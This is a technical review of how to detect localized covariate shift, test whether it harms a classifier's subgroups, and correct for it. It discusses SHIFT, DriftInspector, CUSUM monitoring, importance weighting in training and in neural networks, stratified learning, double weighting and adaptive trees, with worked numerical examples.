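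The experiment used 5,000 old and 10,000 new photographs of celebrities' faces, and 1,000 of the new ones contained a shift. In one task, the shift consisted of faces with glasses, smiles and neckties, and in the other, faces with hats and facial hair. The researchers measured similarity using features from either a general image classifier or a network trained to estimate the density ratio. The table shows how many of the 15 participants in each condition found each change.

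| Features and display | Glasses | Smiles | Neckties | Hats | Facial hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio, neighbours | 7 | 13 | 4 | 15 | 6 |
| Density ratio, clusters | 11 | 7 | 1 | 15 | 2 |
| General, neighbours | 4 | 6 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| General, clusters | 4 | 7 | 1 | 14 | 1 |

Density-ratio features with the neighbour display worked best overall. In the first task, 85% of answers in that condition were correct, compared with 35% to 48% in the other three. People using clusters also named more changes that did not exist. Even in the best condition, only two of the 15 participants found all three changes in the first task, and neckties were hard to find with any display.

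The statistical support for individual differences is modest. Six of the 30 comparisons in the study have p-values below 5%, but none would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 30 tests. Every participant saw data with a real shift, so the study did not measure how often people invent an explanation when nothing has changed.

### What can go wrong

The results depend heavily on how the inputs are represented as numbers. Lu and colleagues first used 64 numbers per input, then repeated their search with 10 and 128. The global test detected a difference every time, but the regions found with 10 numbers were scattered and barely overlapped with the original ones, and the search with 128 found no regions. They measured agreement with their original regions, so the comparison shows that the regions are unstable but not which ones are right.

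*Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data* also reports 80 experiments in which the shifted images were known. In each, the training images either all had or all lacked some attribute, while the new images included both kinds. Density-ratio estimation on raw pixels ranked the shifted images with an average AUROC of 0.57, close to guessing. The same technique applied to features from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, reached 0.80.

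The search gets harder as the number of features grows, even with a good method. Kim and colleagues prove that, if m(x) can change only at a limited rate from point to point, the smallest squared difference between m(x) and the overall proportion that a test can reliably detect at a point shrinks as n^(−2/(2+D)), where n is the number of inputs and D the number of features. No test can improve on that rate. Detecting a difference half as large takes 2^(D+2) times as many inputs, which is 16 times as many with two features and 4,096 times as many with ten.

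How well a method finds the changed region depends on the number of dimensions in which the data actually vary. Kim and colleagues generated 256-pixel images of a straight edge, varying only its angle and position. With 100 images per sample, a local test found most of the differences because the images had only two degrees of freedom. Irrelevant features that vary independently are more harmful. In simulations for their survey, Hinder and colleagues added such features to drifting data, and all the detectors they compared became less accurate. Tests on one feature at a time raised more false alarms, while MMD and classifier tests became less sensitive to the real change.

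A correctly located region can also be irrelevant to performance. None of these searches uses r(x), so a region where the classifier is always right can stand out as clearly as one where it is always wrong. In the road tests, the 53.4% accuracy in telling weeks apart implies a total variation distance of at least about 7 percentage points, but the share of recordings with an uncomfortable driving event differed by only 0.16 points between the two periods (6.24% versus 6.08%).

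## How does one find out whether the change harms the classifier, and for whom?

The inputs in a region can change a great deal without harming anyone. If reviews of garden furniture grow from 2% to 6% of a shop's reviews, and the classifier is wrong on 5% of them and 5% of all other reviews, the overall error stays at 5%. Finding harm therefore requires combining the change in the inputs with the error r(x).

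The answer also depends on how one counts harm. When the share of the clinic's patients with the rare disease grows from 2% to 6%, each of them still has a 30% risk of a wrong answer, but the number of wrong answers in this group rises from 60 to 180 per 10,000 clinic patients. Comparing error rates within the group does not reveal this increase.

### Splitting a subgroup's error in two

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, present SHIFT, a set of tests for subgroups in which a classifier has become worse. Let r_P(x) be the error at x with the source labels and r_Q(x) the error at x with the target labels. For a subgroup A,

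change in error = (average of r_P over A in the target − average of r_P over A in the source) + (average of r_Q − r_P over A in the target).

The change in inputs causes the first part, and the change in labels causes the second. In the earlier example, where the younger patients with the rare disease grow from half of the group to nine-tenths, the first part is 16 percentage points. If a new diagnostic rule also raises the error among the younger patients from 50% to 60%, the second part is 0.9 × 10 = 9 points.

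SHIFT tests each part separately. The null hypothesis for inputs is that the change in inputs raises the error by at most τ in every subgroup that makes up at least ε of both the source and target data. The user sets the tolerance τ and the minimum share ε in advance. With τ = 5 points and ε = 5%, a rejection means that the change in inputs alone has raised the error by more than 5 points in some subgroup that makes up at least 5% of both datasets.

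There are too many possible subgroups to test them all, so SHIFT splits the data. It fits models of r_P(x) and the density ratio w(x) on one portion and uses them to construct a candidate subgroup. It then tests only that candidate on the rest, which avoids the penalty for testing many regions. The test also corrects for first-order errors in the fitted models, and its false alarm rate approaches the chosen level as the samples grow.

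For a shift in inputs, the candidate consists of the points where

(r_P(x) − λ)(ω·w(x) − 1) ≥ 0.

SHIFT tries many values of λ and ω and keeps the best pair. The rule selects difficult inputs that have become relatively more common and easy inputs that have become relatively rarer. Both changes raise the group's error rate.

This rule can produce strange groups. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are old and half are young, and the classifier is wrong on 40% of the old and 10% of the young. The share of patients who book online rises from 20% to 60%, but how patients book is unrelated to their age or to the classifier's errors. In the group made up of old patients who book online and young patients who book by phone, the error rate rises from 16% to 28%, although overall error stays at 25% and no patient is more likely to be misclassified than before.

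Singh and colleagues recognise this problem and drop variables that are uncorrelated with the classifier's errors before they search. That would remove the booking method, but it doesn't help when the shifted variable is related to errors. When patients with the rare disease increase from 2% to 6% of all patients, their error rate stays at 30%. But if a group combines them with another 3% of patients, who have a 5% error rate, the group's error rate rises from 15% to 22%. Someone therefore has to check who is in a flagged group before deciding that its members are worse off.

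### Which variables explain the harm?

If the first stage finds a harmed subgroup, a second stage searches for a small set of variables that could explain the harm. For a shift in inputs, SHIFT tests a set by giving its variables their target distribution while keeping the source distribution of the other variables given those in the set. The set is a possible explanation if this partial shift accounts for the rise in error to within τ in every large enough subgroup. This is the null hypothesis, so SHIFT keeps every set that the test fails to reject, which can include poor explanations when there is little data.

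In one simulation, two of four variables shifted by the same amount, but one of those two had almost no effect on the label. The classifier's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 85.5%. SHIFT kept only the variable with the larger effect on the label, while three standard tests for changed variables flagged both.

### How well does SHIFT find the harmed group?

A more local simulation used ten variables and changed only the inputs, by moving the first variable in a subgroup where its values were extreme. The tolerance was zero and the minimum share was 5%. SHIFT detected the shift in 94% of random datasets, maximum mean discrepancy in 46%, and a kernel independence test in none. Singh and colleagues report using 25 datasets, but 94% and 46% of 25 are not whole numbers. Both percentages are possible with 50 datasets, and either number of datasets is enough to show a large difference in power.

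SHIFT had more difficulty identifying the affected subgroup. It recovered the true subgroup with an accuracy of 41.9%, compared with 73.7% in a similar simulation where only the labels changed. Singh and colleagues call this reasonable. If the figure is the share of points that SHIFT classified correctly, it is poor, because the subgroup held about 8% of the data and a rule that put no points in the subgroup would score about 92%. Part of the mismatch may arise because SHIFT searches for the group with the largest rise in error, which need not be the group whose inputs changed. A rejection is therefore much stronger evidence that some group is harmed than that SHIFT has flagged the right group.

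Singh and colleagues studied a model that predicts whether heart failure patients will be readmitted within 30 days. They moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay, and used 7,468 test cases from the first and 6,515 from the second. Average accuracy fell by 6.1 points. Both first-stage tests were significant. The subgroup that SHIFT found for inputs contained 41.8% of the target data, and its accuracy fell by 15.4 points. If its share was similar at the first hospital, this subgroup accounts for the whole average fall.

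The leading explanation for both inputs and labels was the number of visits to the emergency department. The researchers checked the data extraction and found that the two hospitals had computed this number differently. After they corrected it, the test for inputs was no longer significant. The case shows that naming a variable is useful in practice, but it isn't strictly covariate shift. As with the damaged sensor, the same recorded value meant different things at the two hospitals, so P(y | x) changed as well.

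A test on online comments comes closer to local covariate shift. A classifier labelled comments as toxic or not. The source data were comments that did not mention women, and the target data were comments that did. Accuracy was only 1.3 points lower on the target data, but SHIFT found that the change in inputs had lowered accuracy by more than 5 points in a subgroup with at least 5% of the comments. It found no evidence of harm from a change in labels (p = 0.83). In the target data, this subgroup contained more comments on politics, race and identity.

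Singh and colleagues also applied SHIFT to health insurance data, mainly to compare ways of updating a model. For any use of SHIFT, they recommend setting the minimum share so that it corresponds to at least 100 data points. A region with 2% of the inputs therefore needs about 5,000 points from each distribution.

### Checking thousands of subgroups

A simpler approach is to list subgroups in advance and track the accuracy of each. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2024) describes DriftInspector, which does this for every combination of attribute values, such as "women under 36 who work in the private sector", that covers at least a chosen share of the training data. With a minimum share of 1%, a census dataset with 14 attributes yields 192,099 overlapping subgroups.

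For each subgroup, DriftInspector compares a reference window of labelled data with a recent one. It estimates accuracy in each window as (correct + 1) / (total + 2) and divides the difference by its standard error. A result above 5 counts as drift. If a subgroup goes from 95 correct answers out of 100 to 60 out of 100, the result is 6.4, so DriftInspector detects drift. If it goes from 19 out of 20 to 12 out of 20, the estimated accuracy falls by nearly the same amount, but the result is only 2.7 and DriftInspector doesn't detect drift.

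The threshold has to be as high as 5 because there are 192,099 subgroups. Under a normal approximation, an unchanged subgroup exceeds it about 6 times in 10 million comparisons, so the chance that at least one of them does is at most about 11%. The actual chance should be lower because the subgroups overlap.

Giobergia and colleagues damaged the data in random subgroups of many sizes. In the census data they flipped labels, which is concept shift. In photographs of faces they blurred the images and left the labels alone, so only the inputs changed. The table gives average rates over all subgroup sizes. The false alarm rates for DDM were calculated from its accuracy and missed drifts.

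| Detector | Flipped labels: missed drifts | Flipped labels: false alarms | Blurred images: missed drifts | Blurred images: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | 25% | 2% | 12% | 7% |
| ADWIN | 45% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Page–Hinkley | 26% | 2% | 2% | 57% |
| DriftInspector | 15% | 2% | 2% | 0% |

The detectors that monitor overall accuracy did about as well as DriftInspector when the subgroup made up at least 10% of the data, so its advantage comes from smaller subgroups. DriftInspector still missed about one in seven drifts in the census data.

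DriftInspector also ranks the subgroups, but overlap between them makes the ranking hard to interpret. In one example, the blurred photographs were of young people with wavy hair, big lips and lipstick, who made up 7.5% of the test data. This subgroup ranked 17th, and the top four were narrower versions of it, such as those who also had an oval face and heavy makeup. Someone who looked only at the top-ranked subgroup would have found affected people but described the group too narrowly.

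The reliance on training data is a more serious limit for local covariate shift, because a kind of input that was almost absent from that data is not on the list of subgroups, even if it later becomes common. The method also needs enough labels in each subgroup.

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each subgroup with all other patients instead of with its own past, and applies a Bonferroni correction. That comparison would flag the clinic's patients with the rare disease even if nothing had changed, because the classifier is wrong for 30% of them and 5% of everyone else. One needs a comparison over time to see whether the classifier serves them worse than before. But predicting the harm from a growing group requires the comparison between groups, because the extra error is the growth in the group's share times the difference between its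 error rate and everyone else's.

### Testing inputs and errors together

One can run a two-sample test on the inputs and the errors together instead of listing subgroups. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) define z as 1 when a prediction is correct and 0 when it is wrong. They then test whether the joint distribution of patient characteristics and z is the same before and after deployment.

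Suppose two equally large groups both have an error rate of 10%, which then falls to 2% in one group and rises to 18% in the other. The average is still 10%, so a test of average accuracy can't detect the change. But the joint distribution has changed, and with enough labelled cases, a test of that distribution can detect the regional failure.

Under covariate shift, however, the indicator z may add nothing. If the classifier and P(y | x) stay fixed, so does the probability of a correct prediction at each x. The joint distribution of x and z then changes exactly when the distribution of x does, and by the same total variation distance. A test on the full inputs and z will therefore detect harmless shifts too, and it requires labels, which a test on inputs alone does not. The indicator helps when labels have shifted, or when the test uses only a coarse description of patients, such as age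 group. A change in the mix of patients within an age group can then appear as a change in z.

Dolin and colleagues propose treating the search for affected subgroups as an optimisation problem, where the goal is to find the subgroup above a minimum size with the largest fall in performance. They list this problem as open. SHIFT and DriftInspector are partial answers to it.

### Monitoring over time with cumulative sums

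All these tests compare two fixed sets of data, whereas a hospital receives new cases every day. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations until they are too large to put down to chance. Let mᵢ be the performance in batch i, μ its usual average and k an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart for a fall in performance starts at zero and follows

Sᵢ = min(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + mᵢ − μ + k).

The chart signals drift when Sᵢ drops below −h. Suppose μ is 68%, k is 6 points and h is 20 points. If performance drops to 50%, each batch contributes 50 − 68 + 6 = −12, so Sᵢ reaches −24 at the second batch and the chart signals drift. If performance drops only to 64%, each batch contributes 64 − 68 + 6 = +2, and Sᵢ stays at zero apart from chance variation.

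Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, tried this on a model that detects suspicious findings in mammograms. They monitored its sensitivity (the fraction of positive images it detects), which was 67.9% overall. They set h to four standard deviations and simulated 200 batches of 1,000 images. After batch 100, they raised the share of one group on which the model performed poorly by 30 percentage points, without changing the proportion of positives within it. This is the second form of local shift, in which a region grows but its contents do not change.

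The delay was one batch, with one false alarm, when the growing group was Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, and two batches, with four false alarms, when it was patients aged 80 or over. Kundu and colleagues had tuned k to 6 points in both cases.

These delays are short partly because the shift was so large. The first group grew from less than 1% of images to about 31%. It had only 67 positive images in the whole dataset, and each later batch needed about 12, so the simulation must have reused the same images many times. The chart also tracks sensitivity for the whole batch, not for the group alone. If the share of patients aged 80 or over had grown by 3 percentage points instead of 30, overall sensitivity could have fallen by at most about 4 points, which is less than k, so the sum would not have tended to build up.

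A separate chart for the group aged 80 or over would avoid this dilution, but it would be slow. At its original share, the group contributes about two positive images per batch, so it would take about 15 batches to collect as many as the whole population supplies in one.

### When labels are missing

The labelled cases may not be representative of all cases. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of patients in high-income areas, who can attend appointments more easily and so are more likely to get a label. Suppose a clinic has equal numbers of patients from rich and poor areas, and its classifier has an error rate of 5% on the first group and 15% on the second. If the clinic learns the true diagnosis for 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, the error rate among labelled cases is 7%, while the rate among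 all patients is 10%. Weighting each labelled case by one over its probability of having a label corrects this, provided one can estimate that probability and it is never zero.

One can estimate performance under covariate shift without target labels, because r(x) is the same in the source and the target. The formula for the input part of SHIFT therefore contains r_P but not r_Q. The general method is importance weighting, which weights each source example in proportion to w(x) so that the weighted error estimates the error on the target.

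Weights based on many features are unreliable. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) lets users define a few groups, called slices, and weights source examples by how much more common their combination of slices has become. In one test, the share of blurry photographs rose from 1% to 30%. A classifier was right on 97.5% of the sharp images and 91% of the blurry ones, so its accuracy fell from 97.4% to 95.6%. With "blurry" as the only slice, Mandoline's estimate of the new accuracy was off by 0.16 percentage points on average. Weights from a classifier trained on image features were off by 0.53 points, and the unweighted source accuracy was off by 1.74.

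Such an estimate rests on three assumptions.

- The label probabilities must stay the same. If they change, old errors no longer represent new ones.
- The slices must capture every change that affects performance. If the clinic has one slice for the rare disease, and the patients with it become younger while their number stays the same, the weights don't change. The estimate for the group stays at 30% error when the true figure is 46%.
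- Every slice in the target must contain source examples.

Slices that are too coarse can leave a large error, as in a difficult language test where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The target data consisted only of pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first. The second sentence does not follow in half of these pairs, compared with only 1.7% of such pairs in the original source data. Chen and colleagues moved 1% of the target collection into the source so that it would contain relevant examples to weight. A single slice for reused words gave an average error of 16.9 points. Three further sets of slices, which covered sentence structure and the model's uncertainty among other things, reduced the error to 5.9 points, and a slice based on a classifier that separates source from target reduced it to 0.6.

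Later methods make different assumptions, but they still need some. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows both covariates and labels to shift, provided the shift involves only a few features. *Entropic Projection Alignment* reports a detection power of 0.848 for shifts in a few inputs, with linear models, compared with about 0.14 for earlier methods. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) estimates labels for new inputs by matching them to old ones, and acknowledges that estimation without labels is feasible only under additional constraints. It also offers a version that measures the classifier's uncertainty. That version can miss the failure of the threshold classifier described earlier, because the classifier may be fully confident when it extends the wrong label into a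 stretch without training data.

All these estimates are least reliable where source data are scarce. Suppose the source in the photograph test had 2,000 labelled images, 20 of them blurry. Each blurry image would get a weight of 30, and each sharp one about 0.7. With only 20 blurry images, the estimated accuracy on them would have a standard error of 6.4 points, which would give the overall estimate a standard error of at least 1.9 points. Chen and colleagues' error bound includes a term proportional to the largest weight.

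A few new labels from the thin region help more there than a better estimator. Dolin and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs on which models are least certain, but this can miss regions where the models are confident and wrong. Sampling from each region where the inputs have changed avoids this. If a group makes up 2% of patients, 100 labels drawn at random would include about two of its members, while 100 labels drawn from the group would estimate a true error rate of 30% to within about 9 percentage points either way.

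## Can results be corrected by reweighting only the changed region?

Reweighting a few regions can correct an estimate of a classifier's error, as long as each region contains enough labelled source examples. Reweighting is less reliable for retraining the classifier, especially a large neural network.

Importance weighting rests on an identity. Wherever the source has inputs, Q(x) = w(x) P(x), so

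∫ r(x) Q(x) dx = ∫ w(x) r(x) P(x) dx.

The error on the target equals the average error on the source when each example's error is multiplied by w(x), the ratio of target to source density. This requires that P(y | x) is unchanged and that the source has data wherever the target does. When a shift is confined to a region S, w is 1 everywhere else, so we only need to estimate weights for the examples inside S.

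### A worked example

Suppose region 1's share of inputs doubles, region 2's halves and everything else stays the same. S consists of these two regions, which together hold 12% of inputs both before and after the shift.

| | Source share | Target share | Weight | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 4% | 8% | 2 | 40% |
| Region 2 | 8% | 4% | 0.5 | 5% |
| Everything else | 88% | 88% | 1 | 5% |

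The source error is 6.4%. The weighted error is 0.04 × 2 × 40% + 0.08 × 0.5 × 5% + 0.88 × 5% = 7.8%, which equals the target error.

Weighting makes the estimate noisier because it depends more heavily on some examples than on others. This effect is usually measured by the effective sample size, n / (1 + the variance of w), which *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) credits to work by Kong in the 1990s. In the example, it is 94% of the original sample. If region 1 instead grows from 0.1% to 5% while region 2 shrinks by the same amount, region 1's weight is 50. With 10,000 source examples, about ten come from region 1 and each counts fifty times, so the effective sample size falls to 29% of the original.

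The formula does not depend on what is being averaged. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, argue that it is hard to call it even a reasonable approximation. Here it is too optimistic because the region with the most errors gets the largest weight. With exact weights, 10,000 source examples are worth about 7,300 labelled target examples in the first case, where the formula gives 9,400, and about 680 in the second, where it gives 2,900.

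### The localised estimator

Lu and colleagues apply this idea to the regions that their neighbourhood search finds in road-test data. If region k holds a share p_k of the source and q_k of the target, the weights are

min(q_k / p_k, B) inside region k,

1 everywhere else.

The estimate is the weighted sum of the outcomes divided by the sum of the weights. The cap B limits the influence of any one example but leaves the correction incomplete. When region 1 grows fiftyfold, the true target error is 6.75% and the unweighted estimate is 5.0%. A cap of 10 raises the effective sample size from 29% to 89%, but the estimate reaches only 5.4%.

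The weight of 1 elsewhere is too high if a region grows at the expense of all other inputs. When the clinic's patients with the rare disease go from 2% to 6%, the estimator gives them a weight of 3 and everyone else 1, so they make up 5.8% of the weighted sample, an error that hardly matters. If a region grows from 20% to 60%, the same calculation gives it only 43%, and local weights can no longer correct the shift.

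Whether weighting is worthwhile depends on the size of the sample. Let Δ be the difference between the source and target averages, σ² the variance of a single unweighted outcome and σ_w² the corresponding variance with weights. For large n, Lu and colleagues prove that the weighted estimate has the smaller mean squared error if

Δ² > (σ_w² − σ²) / n.

The left side is the squared bias that weighting removes, and the right side is the variance it adds. In the worked example, Δ is 1.4 percentage points, and weighting improves the estimate when there are more than about 200 labelled source examples. In the fiftyfold case, the threshold is about 3,000. If the classifier errs equally often everywhere, as in the garden furniture example, Δ is zero and weighting only adds variance.

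The proof assumes exact weights, but in practice the regions and their shares are estimates. Using the same data to find a region and to set its weight tends to exaggerate the weight, just as using the same data to find a region and to test it makes p-values too small.

In the synthetic test with an added cluster of values around 2, Lu and colleagues estimated how often a value exceeds 1.5. The weights reduced the error from 6.3 to 1.8 percentage points. Some of the remaining error arises because adding the cluster made all other values a smaller share of the data, but their weight stayed at 1.

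In real road tests, Lu and colleagues estimated how often uncomfortable driving events occurred, not a classifier's error. For cut-ins, they weighted one week's recordings to match two other weeks, and the estimates came within 0.96% and 0.50% of the rates observed in those weeks. They then studied all kinds of driving scenes, about 90,000 a day.

| Target | Day 1 rate, unweighted | Day 1 rate, weighted | Observed rate | Relative error before → after |
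|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | 1.100% | 1.141% | 1.149% | 4.21% → 0.63% |
| Day 3 | 1.100% | 1.165% | 1.176% | 6.49% → 0.97% |

Both corrections remove most of the gap. But if scenes are independent, chance would typically change a day's rate by about 3% of its value, so two target days are too few to establish an accuracy of 1%. An accurate total is also poor evidence that the regions are right. With 10 numbers per scenario, Lu and colleagues found almost entirely different regions, yet the corrected estimate was about as accurate as the original one.

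### Weighting during training

The same weights can go into training. Instead of minimising the average loss on the source examples, the developer minimises

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f is the classifier. This changes the result only if the model has to trade errors in one place against errors in another.

A classifier with a single threshold can't be right everywhere if the correct label is positive below −3 and above 0, and negative in between. Suppose these three regions hold 10%, 50% and 40% of source inputs, from left to right, and 45%, 15% and 40% of target inputs. A threshold at 0 mislabels 10% of the source but 45% of the target. Labelling everything positive mislabels 50% of the source but only 15% of the target. Unweighted training therefore puts the threshold at 0, while weighted training produces a classifier that labels everything positive. A model with two thresholds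 can label every input correctly, so it doesn't need weights.

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows that weights matter when the model family does not contain the true relation and are unnecessary when it does. As the sample grows, unweighted training converges to the best approximation for the source, and weighted training to the best approximation for the target, which are the same when the model can represent the true relation. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to kernel regression, which can be very flexible.

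Even correct weights may leave a simple model unchanged after a local shift, just as retraining on target data can leave the single threshold at 0 when the share of inputs below −3 grows from 1% to 5%. Importance weighting estimates the average loss over the target distribution, and a small region is still a small part of that average. Reducing errors for people in that region would require a weight larger than the density ratio, which would increase errors for others.

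Weights can also do harm by responding to changes that are irrelevant to the label. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, analyze a simple model in which the density ratio for each feature rises linearly from 1 − τ to 1 + τ. Each irrelevant feature that shifts in this way multiplies the excess loss due to limited data by 1 + τ²/3, so 20 such features with τ = 0.5 multiply it by nearly five. Averaging the weights over inputs that are alike in everything relevant to the label removes this increase. Using a single weight for a well-chosen region has a similar effect. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, likewise recommend reducing the number of features before weighting, because this can raise the effective sample size.

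### Do weights work in neural networks?

Reweighting may have no lasting effect on a large network, because the network can usually fit every training example and so doesn't have to favour some over others. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights for the two classes ranging from 1:256 to 256:1. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but it had largely disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. L2 regularisation, which penalises large network parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.

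In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a theory of why weights can lose their effect after long training. The simplest case is a linear classifier on data that a straight boundary can separate. Long training moves the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. Giving an example a weight of 3 is like including it three times, which does not move the boundary because the copies are all in the same place.

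Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, trace the problem to the loss function, not the size of the network. The margin, m, measures how strongly the network favours the correct label. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, shrinks roughly as e^(−m), so a weight of 50 has the same effect as lowering the margin by ln 50, or about 3.9. Margins keep growing during training, so eventually 3.9 makes no difference. If the loss shrinks as 1/m instead, a weight of 50 is equivalent to dividing the margin by 50, which matters however large the margin is. In the paper's image tests, a weighted loss of this kind beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in accuracy.

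Later work has not settled the dispute. *Contextures* (2025) concludes that a broad family of reweighting methods cannot improve on ordinary training, because the resulting models are too similar. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, agree that weights make no difference at the end of training, but show why they help before then. They trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With ordinary training, the network began to tell the two rare digits apart only at step 183, whereas with weighted training it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

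Another option is to keep most of the network and retrain only its last layer, which is usually too small to fit everything. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, find that weights still work there but have to be larger than usual. Let π be the share of the rarer class and δ the number of inputs to the layer divided by the number of examples. For idealised Gaussian data and squared loss, the weight that equalises the two classes' errors is

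(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) × δ / (2π − δ).

If π and δ are both 20%, the weight is 7, compared with the usual 4. If δ is 2π or more, no finite weight equalises the errors. A class with a 2% share therefore needs more than 25 training examples per input to the layer for a finite weight to equalise them. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, also find the standard weights suboptimal in finite samples. They optimise the weights together with the last layer, which improves accuracy when subgroup shares change.

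Most of these experiments weight classes, so they are indirect evidence about regions. Jiao and colleagues weight by input, estimating the density ratio from a small set of features that their network learns first. On photographs of ten kinds of object from four collections, accuracy was 68.9% with these weights, 67.2% with weights based on the raw images and 66.7% with none. On one synthetic dataset, raw weights lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 81.6%, while weights from learned features raised it to 91.1%. The advantage did not carry over to networks pretrained on a large image collection, where every competing method they list did better on three of the four target collections. They also softened the weights by raising them to a power of at most 1, a common remedy that *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes as a trade-off between correcting the shift and limiting the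 variance.

### Separate models and double weights

Autenrieth, van Dyk and colleagues (2021), in *Stratified Learning*, group inputs instead of weighting them. Their method, StratLearn, estimates the probability that an input comes from the source, given its features. This probability falls as w rises, so inputs with similar probabilities have similar density ratios. StratLearn sorts the pooled inputs by this probability into five equal groups, called strata, and trains a separate model on the source examples in each. Within a stratum, source and target inputs should have nearly the same distribution.

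StratLearn was tested on simulated supernovae, where the task was to identify those of type Ia from measurements of brightness over time. The source had 1,102 labelled objects, mostly bright ones, and the target had 20,216 objects. A random forest had an AUROC of 0.902 without adjustment, 0.923 with the best importance weights and 0.958 with StratLearn. Training on 1,102 labelled objects drawn at random from the target gave 0.972.

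The three strata least like the source contained 63% of the target but only 13, 7 and 4 source objects. Autenrieth and colleagues had to merge these strata with the second one, so a model trained on 144 objects classified most of the target. Half of the 24 source objects in the three strata were of type Ia, compared with 14% of the target objects, so source and target no longer matched closely there. Five equal strata also suit a broad shift better than a local one. A region that grows from 2% of the source to 6% of the target makes up 4% of the pooled inputs, which is at most a fifth of one stratum.

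Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, keep the weights but limit them in a different way. For a chosen cap C,

weight of a source example = min(w(x), C),

weight of a target input = min(C / w(x), 1).

If w is 50 and the cap C is 10, the source example gets a weight of 10 and the target input gets a weight of 0.2. The target weight scales down the evidence for each label, so the classifier becomes less confident where source data are scarce. In the error bound, lowering the cap from 50 to 10 has the same effect as having 25 times as many source examples, but the classifier can then make confident predictions only in a smaller part of the input space.

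One of the two versions of double weighting had the lowest error, or tied for it, in 17 of 21 tests on real and benchmark data. The largest gains were on newsgroup posts from different periods, where its errors were 11% to 22%, compared with 34% to 41% for the best alternative. The results table doesn't include an unweighted classifier, so it compares double weighting only with other corrections and doesn't show how much correction was necessary.

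### When the region has no source data

If the source contains no examples from a region, reweighting cannot correct the results there, because there are no examples to weight. Suppose such a region makes up 5% of the target and the error elsewhere is 5%. The overall error could be anywhere from 4.75%, if the classifier is always right in the region, to 9.75%, if it is always wrong. Double weighting can at most make the classifier's probabilities there nearly equal for all labels, which is useful as a warning that its predictions are unreliable but does not correct them.

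Someone has to collect labels from the region itself. The region holds only 5% of the target, so 100 labels are enough to keep the uncertainty it adds to the overall error below half a percentage point.

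## Should the model be updated everywhere or only where the data changed?

Once a team has labels from the changed region, it can retrain the classifier for everyone or change its behaviour only in that region. A general update can make the classifier worse for groups it used to classify well. A local update avoids that risk but leaves fewer labels to train on.

The type of shift determines which old data are still useful. Under covariate shift all the old labels remain correct, so the team can add the new examples to the old ones. Under concept shift the old labels from the changed region are out of date. Suppose 200 of 10,000 old examples come from a region where the labelling rule has changed, and the team has 50 new labels from it. If the team pools everything, the old examples in that region outnumber the new ones four to one, and the classifier mostly learns the old rule there. It is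 better to drop those 200 and keep the other 9,800.

The best choice also depends on what causes the errors. If the model is too simple, as in the earlier threshold example, retraining the whole model may change nothing, while a separate rule for the region adds the missing boundary. Either kind of update can fix errors caused by too little data, but not those caused by random labels.

### Trees that replace one branch

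*Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (Cabrera Martin, Trovati and colleagues, 2026) traces how adaptive methods became more local. The Streaming Ensemble Algorithm of 2001 trained a new classifier on each block of data and, once its collection of classifiers was full, replaced the one that did worst on the latest block. Unusually good performance in one small region counted for little in that comparison. In 2009 Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced the Hoeffding Adaptive Tree, which replaces individual branches. Decision trees suit local updates because each branch handles only the inputs that meet its conditions.

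An ordinary Hoeffding tree learns from examples one at a time. A leaf splits when the best split leads the second best by more than

ε = √(R² ln(1/δ) / (2n)),

where n is the number of examples at the leaf, R is the range of the score that compares splits, and δ is the accepted risk of a wrong choice. With R = 1 and a risk of one in ten million, a lead of 0.1 requires about 800 examples. A region with 2% of the inputs supplies them in about 40,000 inputs. If it grows to 6%, about 13,000 are enough, so the tree learns a growing region faster without any alarm.

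The adaptive version adds an ADWIN monitor, one of the error-based detectors described earlier, to every node. When a monitor signals a change, the tree grows a replacement for the failing branch and leaves the other branches unchanged.

Monitoring at the branch avoids most of the dilution described earlier. Suppose one branch covers exactly the region with 2% of inputs where the error rate rises from 5% to 60%. With a false alarm setting of 5%, the basic version of ADWIN's test needs about 28 results from that branch before the change and 28 after it. The later results arrive within about 1,400 inputs to the whole model. At the root, where the error rate rises by only 1.1 points, the same test needs about 140,000 results from before the change and as many from after it.

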